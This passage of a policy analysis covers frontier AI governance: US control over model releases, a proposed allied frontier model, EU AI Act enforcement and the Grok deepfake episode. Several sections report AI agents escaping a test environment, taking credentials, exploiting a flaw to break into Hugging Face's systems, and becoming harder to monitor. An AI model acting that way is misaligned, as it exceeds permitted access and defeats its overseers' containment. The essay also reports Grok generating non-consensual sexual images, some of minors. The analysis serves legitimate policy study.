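In July a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that decisions on when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". The official was disputing a report that the government had approved GPT-5.6, and said it neither required nor granted such approval. Formally, this is right. President Trump's executive order of 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners get them, and states that nothing in this scheme authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

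Ten days later Lutnick required a licence, and a company that publicly disagreed with him withdrew its best product the same evening. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted a staggered release it said it disliked. American developers therefore make their own release decisions until their government objects strongly enough. The control argument is right on this point, and it is hard to imagine an outside state getting a product withdrawn worldwide within hours.

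The power was cruder than it looked, though. Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, all Americans, including criminals, could have kept using Fable 5 with the bypass still open. The government had also helped test the safeguards before launch, but it learned of the bypass afterwards from another company's research, whereas the knowledge argument implies that a host state would be the first to know.

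In July, several of OpenAI's most capable models escaped a test environment that the company had believed was isolated. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", and blame the people who switched off safeguards in a test environment that wasn't secure. They also note that regulators focus on the terms of public release, while this failure happened inside the developer. Meta reported in August that its AI had also hacked another company.

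OpenAI and Meta were both under US jurisdiction, so hosting a developer is not sufficient for preventing the harm it does. In support of the control argument, the United States had the power to impose rules on testing and chose not to, so a host state that wanted such rules could probably do more than anyone else. But a country deciding whether to pay for a national developer has to ask how its own government would behave once it had one. Trump's order opens by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and France made a similar argument in 2023, with a much smaller company to protect.

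After the summer's breaches, the White House again chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors might find a badly isolated test environment before a model escapes from it, and a company that signed in public would face some consequences for ignoring them. If it did ignore them, the government could threaten another letter like Lutnick's, but a ban on foreign customers would do little about a model that the company is still testing in its own data centre.

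## The proposal for a jointly built allied frontier model

Days after the June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Leicht (2026) set out in *The Moonshot* what it would take for a group of US allies to build a frontier model together. The essay departs from his usual advice to middle powers, for example in *Import Imperatives*, which is to import frontier AI. He says readers may take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work.

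### The conditional argument

The argument for an allied model assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, so that a slightly older model is a poor substitute. It also assumes that the US government may cut off its allies at any moment, and that no trade deal or mutual dependence will restrain it. If both assumptions hold, a state either owns a frontier model or is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht, himself a critic, says that critics dispute only the premises and that nobody disputes the logic.

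In an interview with Reed (2026) that month, Leicht said that countries without frontier models would by default take on all the risk of AI and very little of the benefit. A jointly owned model, though, would do more to secure the benefit than to reduce the risk. Owning a model guarantees access to it, which matters a good deal for cyber defence, but gives no control over the foreign models that criminals may use. Employers can also replace staff with a European model as easily as with a foreign one.

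### What the money would buy

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His separate estimates add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing capacity and existing public supercomputers | 25 |
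| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Power plants and grid improvements | 10 |
| Running costs for energy | 3 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, but a rough check supports the largest one. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, which comes to $250–300 billion at the price per gigawatt that Mistral's chief executive gave the French parliament. Some smaller figures are less reliable. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5–8 million a year he proposes for each, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. The $80 billion, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes", would pay for cheaper electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centres and dividends for people the project leaves worse off.

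The project would cost an average of $125 billion a year. The six G7 members other than the United States had a combined GDP of roughly $21 trillion in 2025, so their governments would spend about 0.6% of GDP on it each year. Leicht doubts that Britain and Japan would join, and thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Their combined GDP is about $25 trillion, so their share would be 0.5%.

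In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. The allied project would spend about a sixth as much annually, and the four companies would spend the equivalent of its whole budget in a little over eight months. Leicht thinks such comparisons are misleading because the American companies need most of their computing capacity to serve billions of customers, which the project would not have to do at first. Still, the coalition would have far less to spend than the rivals it was trying to catch.

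The allies could therefore afford it, but they have shown no sign of wanting to spend on this scale. The EU's plan for large AI computing sites is worth €20 billion, which Chatham House compares with the $500 billion announced for Stargate, an American data-centre project. Leicht told Reed that he expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the price, so a coalition that agreed in mid-2027 would pay about $700 billion.

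Spending would not stop after four years. Leicht expects a first rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and, if things go well, a frontier model about two years after launch. He adds that having a frontier model "helps for about three months". American developers pay for each new model with revenue from the last. The allied project would have few customers at first, so governments would have to keep subsidising it and perhaps push their own companies to buy from it.

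### Why he expects it not to happen

The plan assumes that the United States is an unreliable supplier of models, but it would need American chips. Washington could easily block their sale, since one American company, Nvidia, designs nearly all the chips the project would need. Leicht answers in part that Nvidia likes having many customers and has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. He also proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things that American chip supply depends on, including Dutch chip-making machines and, if East Asian states joined, memory chips.

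This might work while Washington considers the project a waste of European money, but it becomes less convincing as the project begins to succeed and American intelligence agencies would start to worry about it. The threat is also weaker without South Korea, the main source of those memory chips, and Leicht thinks South Korea is unlikely to join. A coalition that uses its chokepoints to protect the project also cannot trade them for access to American models.

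Staff might be easier to get than chips, but they would be expensive. Leicht wants about seven founders on packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, the 150 senior researchers, and some 3,000 other technical staff. Most would have to come from the American developers, because they would bring those companies' methods. He describes this kind of hiring as more or less legal industrial espionage and expects it to get harder as companies keep their research teams further apart. The new staff would also need AI coding agents, which already do much of the work at frontier developers. The best agents are American, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones.

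Washington could also retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. In the interview, Leicht mentions tariffs and an end to intelligence sharing, with Ukraine as the obvious pressure point. He concedes that no clever AI policy would solve this. The United States could instead make one member a better offer, such as data centres and an exemption from export controls. To keep members from accepting such offers, Leicht would have them irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and computing capacity at the start.

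The members would have to agree on who controls the model. Leicht proposes a structure like a private company's, run by its founders and largely publicly owned, as Airbus was in its early years. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial rank to deal with it. States outside the core could buy guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. Leicht does not say how the core members would divide their votes, or who would decide whether to release a dangerous model.

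This is a serious omission for a state that wants to influence harm. Even if the control argument is right about host states, no member of a coalition could direct training and release alone. Canada, for example, might want to hold a model back and be outvoted. The country whose data centres held the parameters might also be able to cut off the other members' access in a crisis. A French minister who objects to the United States having that power would presumably prefer that France and Germany held it, but an Australian minister might not see much difference.

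Leicht predicts that "none of this will happen". Finance ministries would have to borrow heavily for a speculative venture with no business case, while facing American pressure and voters who may dislike AI more each year.

### Cheaper forms of cooperation

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, published before the AI summit in India in February 2026, also asks middle powers to pool the costs of frontier development. It suggests Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as partners for the EU. But it proposes that they seek a different route to the frontier through joint research on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robotics. The think tank argues that this research could produce breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheaper. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* similarly recommends shared training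 runs and research bets that do not depend on matching American scale.

Leicht considers these bets reasonable as part of a portfolio but a poor basis for a guarantee. If a radically better method exists, he argues, a developer with vast computing capacity will probably find it first. That seems right, but a research club could fail without costing anyone half a trillion dollars, and it gives Washington much less reason to retaliate.

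Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches: a state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge. The capability club and Leicht's project are both ways of sharing sovereignty. Chatham House considers complete independence unattainable for most countries, and it treats alignment as a respectable choice for states with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. Aligned states get the best technology without having to develop it, but they are exposed whenever the superpower's priorities change and may have to adopt its rules and values.

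Leicht would prefer a partnership led by the United States. American companies would build the models and allies would supply machinery, advanced manufacturing and data centres, so each side would need the other. Forethought, a research group, suggests similar ways to secure access, including hosting data centres for American developers in return for guarantees and buying shares in the developers. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks this approach, arguing that it would lead to further capture by American companies. Her worry is reasonable, since allies' business with American companies did not restrain Washington in June. But allies were not so deeply integrated then, so the June order does not show whether deeper integration would have helped.

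A national model that stays somewhat behind the frontier is cheaper still. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on middle powers and foundation models, defends such models as a fallback that is always available, while access to American AI remains the priority. Leicht thinks they are of little use either way. If Washington restricts access to the best models, developers elsewhere can no longer learn from them, and their own models fall too far behind to be useful. If it doesn't, a state may as well import American models. But June's interruption fits neither case, since it lasted only weeks. A fallback like Mistral's is quite useful during such an interruption, and it costs a tiny fraction of $500 billion.

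### When building would pay

The choice between these options depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) focus on two variables, how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is. Together these variables produce four possible worlds, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

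In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. Developers learn to block distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies restrict who may use the best models. This is roughly the future Leicht has in mind.

By his reasoning, a joint frontier model can be worthwhile only where the premium is large. Where it is small, a state can download a nearly as good model for free, whether progress is fast or slow, so the $500 billion would buy little extra protection. Among the worlds with a large premium, owning a model would be worth most in Chokepoint World, but catching up would also be hardest there. Slow progress would suit a coalition better, because the frontier would move less while the coalition built its model. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the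 speed of progress and the size of the premium are linked, since development that relies on ever more computing power may produce both rapid progress and a growing lead.

Even for Chokepoint World, they advise some middle powers to seek a supply-chain position that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every scenario, whereas a joint model is valuable in only one or two and has to survive American opposition in either case.

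The premium seems to have grown in the autumn of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and Tom's Hardware now reports a possible lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, because of tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation. These changes bring Leicht's scenario closer. But a state with a nine-month-old model is still much better off than one with none, and the next Chinese release could reverse a few months of widening.

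### Whether another frontier developer would reduce harm

Leicht argues from power and access, and says little about whether one more frontier developer would make the world safer. There is reason to think it would make the world more dangerous, because a new competitor may push the others to move faster and there would be one more place where an accident can happen.

The argument about competition is mostly theoretical. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines who prevails, and argues that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, a coalition that started years late would be joining a race it had little chance of winning. The coalition might also make it harder to slow AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are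 six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow American work. The United States can therefore slow its own companies without quickly losing its lead, because its rivals would slow too. An allied developer able to advance the frontier independently would make that somewhat harder, and would give Chinese developers another leader to follow. The size of this effect is a guess, since nobody has observed how the existing companies respond to a state-funded rival of this size.

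The accident argument has better evidence. The breaches of summer 2026 happened at OpenAI and Meta, both experienced developers. The allied project would have new staff, new data centres in several countries and a strong incentive to hurry. Leicht's budget pays for "somewhat secure" data centres, and he wants the organisation to copy today's frontier developers because theirs is the only structure known to work. An organisation that copied them would probably have some of the same kinds of accidents.

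Supporters can reply that a public project would be free to put safety first. Leicht says it would have less commercial reason than American companies to build addictive products or rush AI into workplaces. The Oxford Martin School sees unmet demand for reliable AI in high-value industries, and thinks middle powers with strong data protection and courts are well placed to meet it. If a safer model sold well, other developers might have to match it. Members would also have their own evidence of what frontier models can do, which most governments lacked in June.

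The point about evidence is the strongest part of this reply. A government that helps train a model can see its failures before release and compare them with what other developers claim. But helping to train a model is an expensive way to learn, and some of the questions raised in June did not require it. Anyone with ordinary access to Anthropic's weaker models could have checked the company's claim about what those models could do.

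No public body has ever trained a frontier model, so no precedent supports the claim that one would set higher standards. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a public developer can be more open about its data, but Apertus is far too weak to pose the dangers at issue. The commercial restraint Leicht describes would also be temporary. Once the model was good enough to be dangerous, the project would start selling it, and governments that had put in $500 billion would want their money back. The governments could protect themselves by giving each member a veto over release from the start. Leicht's plan has no such veto, and his czars' duties include warning governments when they come too close to impeding progress.

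## The EU AI Act: regulating developers based abroad

The EU has so far chosen to regulate frontier models rather than pay for one. Under its AI Act, a developer based anywhere in the world must meet safety rules to sell a general-purpose AI model to the EU's 450 million people. France objected to the rules on these models in 2023, but they were kept and have bound developers since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to punish developers who break them. No other outside jurisdiction seems to have gone as far. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the nineteen other places they studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

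### How the Act reaches California

The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies established elsewhere (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). A San Francisco company that trains a model and sells access to it in Germany must therefore appoint a representative in the EU, document how it built the model, and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

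These duties apply to fairly weak models as well as strong ones. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. This means roughly that a model's unusual capabilities could do large-scale harm in the EU, including through the many products that rely on the model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The amount of computation used in training is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

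*Article 55* of the Act sets the extra duties. The company must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from intruders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but does not include job losses. Most of the work these duties require has to happen during training and release, which, according to the control argument, only a host state can direct.

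The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to developers whose models carry systemic risk. Under that chapter, they must write down in advance which risks they will test for and how much risk they will accept, bring in outside evaluators, and keep monitoring the model after release.

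OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls Meta the notable exception among leading Western developers. Meta still has to meet its duties, because they come from the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to find its own way of showing that it complies, instead of using the accepted one that the Code provides.

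Under the Code, developers choose their own risk thresholds and report their own results. In an open letter in November 2026, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about how much computing power a company used (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

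### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to correct faults, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

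So far the AI Office has only asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. One set required developers of the most advanced models to explain how they secure the models, who tests them externally and how they monitor their use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Many developers had therefore not published the summary a year after the duty to do so took effect, although it is one of the Act's simpler requirements. Some may not be late, because models already on the market in August 2025 have longer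 to comply.

The summer's escapes, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, raise harder questions. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for Reuters). Both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In early November it sent more, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

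Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why a second round of questions was necessary in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies file incident reports, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's and California's reporting rules that found another gap: developers have no duty to report near misses.

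OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, though it might wait until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone or restricted a model.

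In June Lutnick got two models switched off in an evening, whereas the Commission has taken more than four months to reach the point where it might open a case. The Commission is slower partly because its decisions have to survive in court, and Lutnick's order might not have. But an AI agent can break into a company in hours, and judging by this record, the EU would not help to stop it.

Staffing is part of the problem. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can now draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting on the escapes on 9 October, and it is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. It has also opened a confidential channel for developers' employees to report violations. This could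 become its best source of information, since employees know what a company left out of its report. The office can do all of this without a European frontier developer, though having one nearby would make it easier to hire experienced staff.

### Does the Act cover a test?

The Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over a test in a Californian data centre, even if it goes badly wrong.

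Virkkunen disagrees, and has said that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle (Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*). A Commission official took a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Hugging Face is based in New York but has French founders and a Paris office.

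The official's reading is awkward, because it makes the rules apply only after containment has failed. People who know of the planned proceedings described a more useful theory to Bloomberg, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this, since it covers risks from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. The companies can answer that the article is about models on the market, and that an unreleased model doesn't yet legally count as a general-purpose AI model. Much may depend on which models escaped, which the Commission has also asked. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, the research exemption would hardly apply.

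If a court sided with the companies, the EU would have little say over the stage at which the summer's accidents happened. A European developer would enjoy the same exemption, however, because it applies wherever a company is based. EU legislators wrote it to protect research, and they could narrow it. If they did, a developer based in Europe would be easier to supervise. Inspectors could enter a laboratory in Paris, whereas the EU has a weak claim to supervise experiments in California on a model that no European can buy.

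### The largest fine and the cost of leaving

For any company with turnover above €500 million, 3% is more than €15 million, so the percentage sets the limit for the leading developers. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. The Commission has to use turnover from the previous financial year, so the most it could fine OpenAI in 2026 is about $390 million. The limit for 2027 will be much higher because the company is growing quickly.

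OpenAI could avoid the Act by leaving the EU. But a company that makes more than 3% of its sales there would lose more revenue in one year by leaving than it would pay under the largest fine. OpenAI doesn't publish its EU sales, but the EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy, so 15% of sales is a reasonable guess. At that share, leaving would have cost OpenAI almost $2 billion of its 2025 revenue, five times the largest fine, with similar or larger losses every year afterwards. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving customers takes expensive computing capacity, some of which OpenAI could sell elsewhere while chips are scarce. Even so, it would be odd to leave the EU just to escape a fine.

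Paying the fine and carrying on might be less odd. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model for another month of tests could decide breaking the rules was cheaper, at least the first time.

The power to withdraw a model is supposed to deal with such a company. But withdrawal would also hurt the hospitals and utilities that use the model to find flaws in their own networks, much as Lutnick's order did in June. The dependence argument is strongest here, because the Commission can credibly threaten to remove a model only if Europeans have a decent substitute. For cyber defence, the open models are still well behind. Mistral's models make the threat a little more credible for office work. A European frontier model would make it much more credible.

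### One model, many markets

How this turns out also matters to people outside Europe, because companies may adopt EU rules worldwide if following one standard is cheaper than following several. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt the systems that store personal data and record consent, and then had little reason to run a laxer version elsewhere.

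In a 2026 paper that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph argues that AI is different because the expensive part, the trained model, can stay identical everywhere while the risk assessments and disclosures around it vary. A developer can therefore give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost. In 2025, Iradukunda had argued instead that companies that sign the Code will apply it globally, because its safety measures act on the model itself and it is costly to make a different model for each market.

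They disagree less than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may mean changing the model, and thinks EU requirements could shape these models if the EU specifies the requirements early enough. The remaining dispute is over which duties change the model, which is easier to judge one duty at a time.

A model has only one set of parameters to steal, so a developer that improves its security to satisfy the EU protects people everywhere. Outside evaluators examine the same model that the developer sells worldwide, and if they find a dangerous fault before release, the developer will normally fix it for all customers. Iradukunda is therefore probably right about testing and security. Incident reports, however, go to Brussels, and help a regulator in Canberra only if the Commission passes them on. Filters may or may not protect people outside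 the EU. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer could run a strict version in Europe and a loose one elsewhere. Christoph would call the training-data summary mere documentation, but it has to be public, so a Brazilian novelist can read it as easily as a French one.

There is much less evidence of what companies have done than of what they have reason to do. The leading developers publish safety frameworks of the kind the Code requires, but Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, before the Act was law. Meta published one in February 2025 but refused to sign the Code. At most, the Act makes it harder for these companies to stop publishing frameworks. California's 2025 law also requires large frontier developers to publish one, so the American companies would still have to do so if the EU repealed the Act.

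Delayed launches are no better as evidence. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for several months in 2023, and Meta withheld some of its Llama models in 2024. Both cases came before the duties on general-purpose models applied, and had more to do with data protection than with the Act. Bertuzzi expected that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late once enforcement began, but that was a forecast. The US government caused the best-documented interruption to Europeans' access to AI models in 2026.

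Access for European officials may be a better example of the Act's influence. Virkkunen said before August that developers would soon have to give the Commission access to models where necessary, and the approaching deadline may have helped the cybersecurity agency ENISA get test access by September. But Anthropic had already made its offer in the spring. The Act has clearly caused the incident reports and the replies to the AI Office, and it has given companies a legal reason to keep outside testers involved. Nobody has yet documented a developer training a model differently, or holding one back worldwide, because of the Act.

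### Leicht's objection

Leicht writes in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that the size of the European economy long made technology companies put up with costly rules, but that this "has lately started failing". In later work, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, he argues that regulation by middle powers was only ever a marginal constraint on frontier development and has become counterproductive. He says it used to work because few people in Washington paid attention to it. Now that the US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic matter, enforcement against a frontier developer is politically fragile. He also expects the cost of compliance to make developers less willing to offer products in a country that may need them to defend itself.

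Leicht cites the repeated delays to the Act. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. These rules govern how people use AI, which is where Leicht advises middle powers to concentrate. But the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, as did the power to enforce them a year later.

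His point about American pressure is stronger. President Trump regularly accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi that Washington could treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had with the EU's digital market rules. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be more provocative than anything the AI Office has done so far. The plan may slip from December to January, and the delay could reflect nervousness about the US reaction as well as paperwork.

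Yet the Commission fined Google €890 million under those digital market rules in July 2026, weeks after the June cut-off. In September, Google changed how it displays search results to avoid favouring its own services. The case concerns competition in search, not AI safety, and Google earns far too much in Europe to leave the market. Still, an American developer changed a product because of EU rules, under the same administration that Leicht thinks has made such enforcement unworkable.

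There is even less evidence that the Act backfires. ENISA was getting its access in the same weeks that the AI Office was sending out its first requests for information, so the requests did not stop the companies from cooperating. OpenAI's head of policy for the region told Bertuzzi that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the Act and would continue to do so. A company would say that to its regulator anyway, but it would be unlikely to say it if it were about to leave the market. The political pressure may also ease a little. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the EU is newly hopeful of an agreement on global rules. But Trump keeps most of his power over tariffs and export controls, and could retaliate without Congress.

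Leicht is right that the Act has not yet visibly constrained frontier development, but by early December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months and had used only the mildest of them. The signatories of the open letter want it to use the rest, which include evaluations, fines and removal from the market. If the Commission found that OpenAI should have assessed the risk of a breakout before its July test, and the courts upheld that finding, the EU would have held a foreign frontier developer responsible for what happened inside its own laboratory.

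## Grok's image generator: acting on use instead of on building

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's social network X began letting users ask Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI, to alter pictures of real people, and Grok posted the results on the network. Many users asked it to undress the people in the pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in eleven days and that 23,000 of them showed children, according to Lasi.lv's *Neķītrais mākslīgais intelekts*. One victim, an Englishwoman, said people made more pictures of her once they noticed she was upset.

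Governments outside the United States had no say over how xAI trained Grok, but they could act against X, against the internet providers that connect people to it, and against users in their own countries. Several did so within about three weeks of the launch.

### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia announced on 10 January 2026 that it had blocked Grok. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026). Malaysia followed within a day, and Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported that the two were the first countries to block the chatbot. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026).

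Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, gave the fullest reasons for blocking Grok. X had answered its warnings on 7 and 9 January, mainly by pointing to the button for reporting posts. Bernama (2026) reported that the regulator said this "failed to address the inherent risks" in the tool's design and operation, and that it would keep the block until X had effective safeguards. Malaysian officials could reach this judgement without access to the model because they could see what Grok produced and what X proposed to do about it.

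Britain and the EU investigated instead of blocking Grok. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, wrote to X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block it. The European Commission first ordered X to keep all its records on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of annual revenue.

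X gave way in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still made the pictures. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it "insulting" to offer the service to anyone who paid. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of real people. The change applied where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The MCMC met X on 21 January, confirmed that X had added safeguards, and lifted the Malaysian block two days later, according to Wong's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026). Indonesia and the Philippines also restored access within weeks.

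The safeguards did not always work. A few days after X's announcement, the European non-profit AI Forensics found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures, Lasi.lv reported. Reuters found the same, even when its testers told Grok that the people shown had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

### Who made X change

X was under pressure in the United States too. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, objected that X was giving people both the editing tool and an audience. California's attorney general began investigating xAI the same week X made its main change, and a new American law was about to require platforms to take down intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a complaint. So many authorities were acting at once that we can't tell from the dates alone which of them X was responding to.

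The form of the changes is better evidence. If X had cared only about American opinion, it would have had little reason to make Grok's behaviour depend on the law of the user's country, although laws also differ between American states. The later British restrictions are stronger evidence, because an American politician would be very unlikely to ask for rules that apply only in Britain. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that people with British internet addresses could no longer make, view or share pornography with the image generator in the standalone Grok service. Grok's companion chatbots had also stopped having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

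Ofcom obtained some of this without a clear legal power. It had said in January that it could not investigate the making of illegal images in standalone Grok, because of gaps in the Online Safety Act. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. The company, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless blocked pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing after talking to Ofcom. It may have cooperated because Ofcom had an open case against its sister company, or because it expected Parliament to close the gap.

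So outside states probably sped up the main change, and Britain almost certainly caused the British restrictions. But all these measures apply to the product, and none of the regulators has reported that xAI retrained its model.

Acting against X also drew political criticism. Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, accused the British government of considering "a Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. Ofcom opened its investigation anyway. The dependence argument had little force here, because no British hospital or power station relied on Grok's image editing.

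A national frontier model would not have helped either, because Malaysians would still have used X and Grok would still have altered their photographs. Grok's developer was based in the United States, but the US government sent xAI no order that January like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. ChatGPT returned with an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Like Malaysia, Italy used a law older than the product to get the service changed, while the underlying model stayed the same.

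### A duty to check before launch

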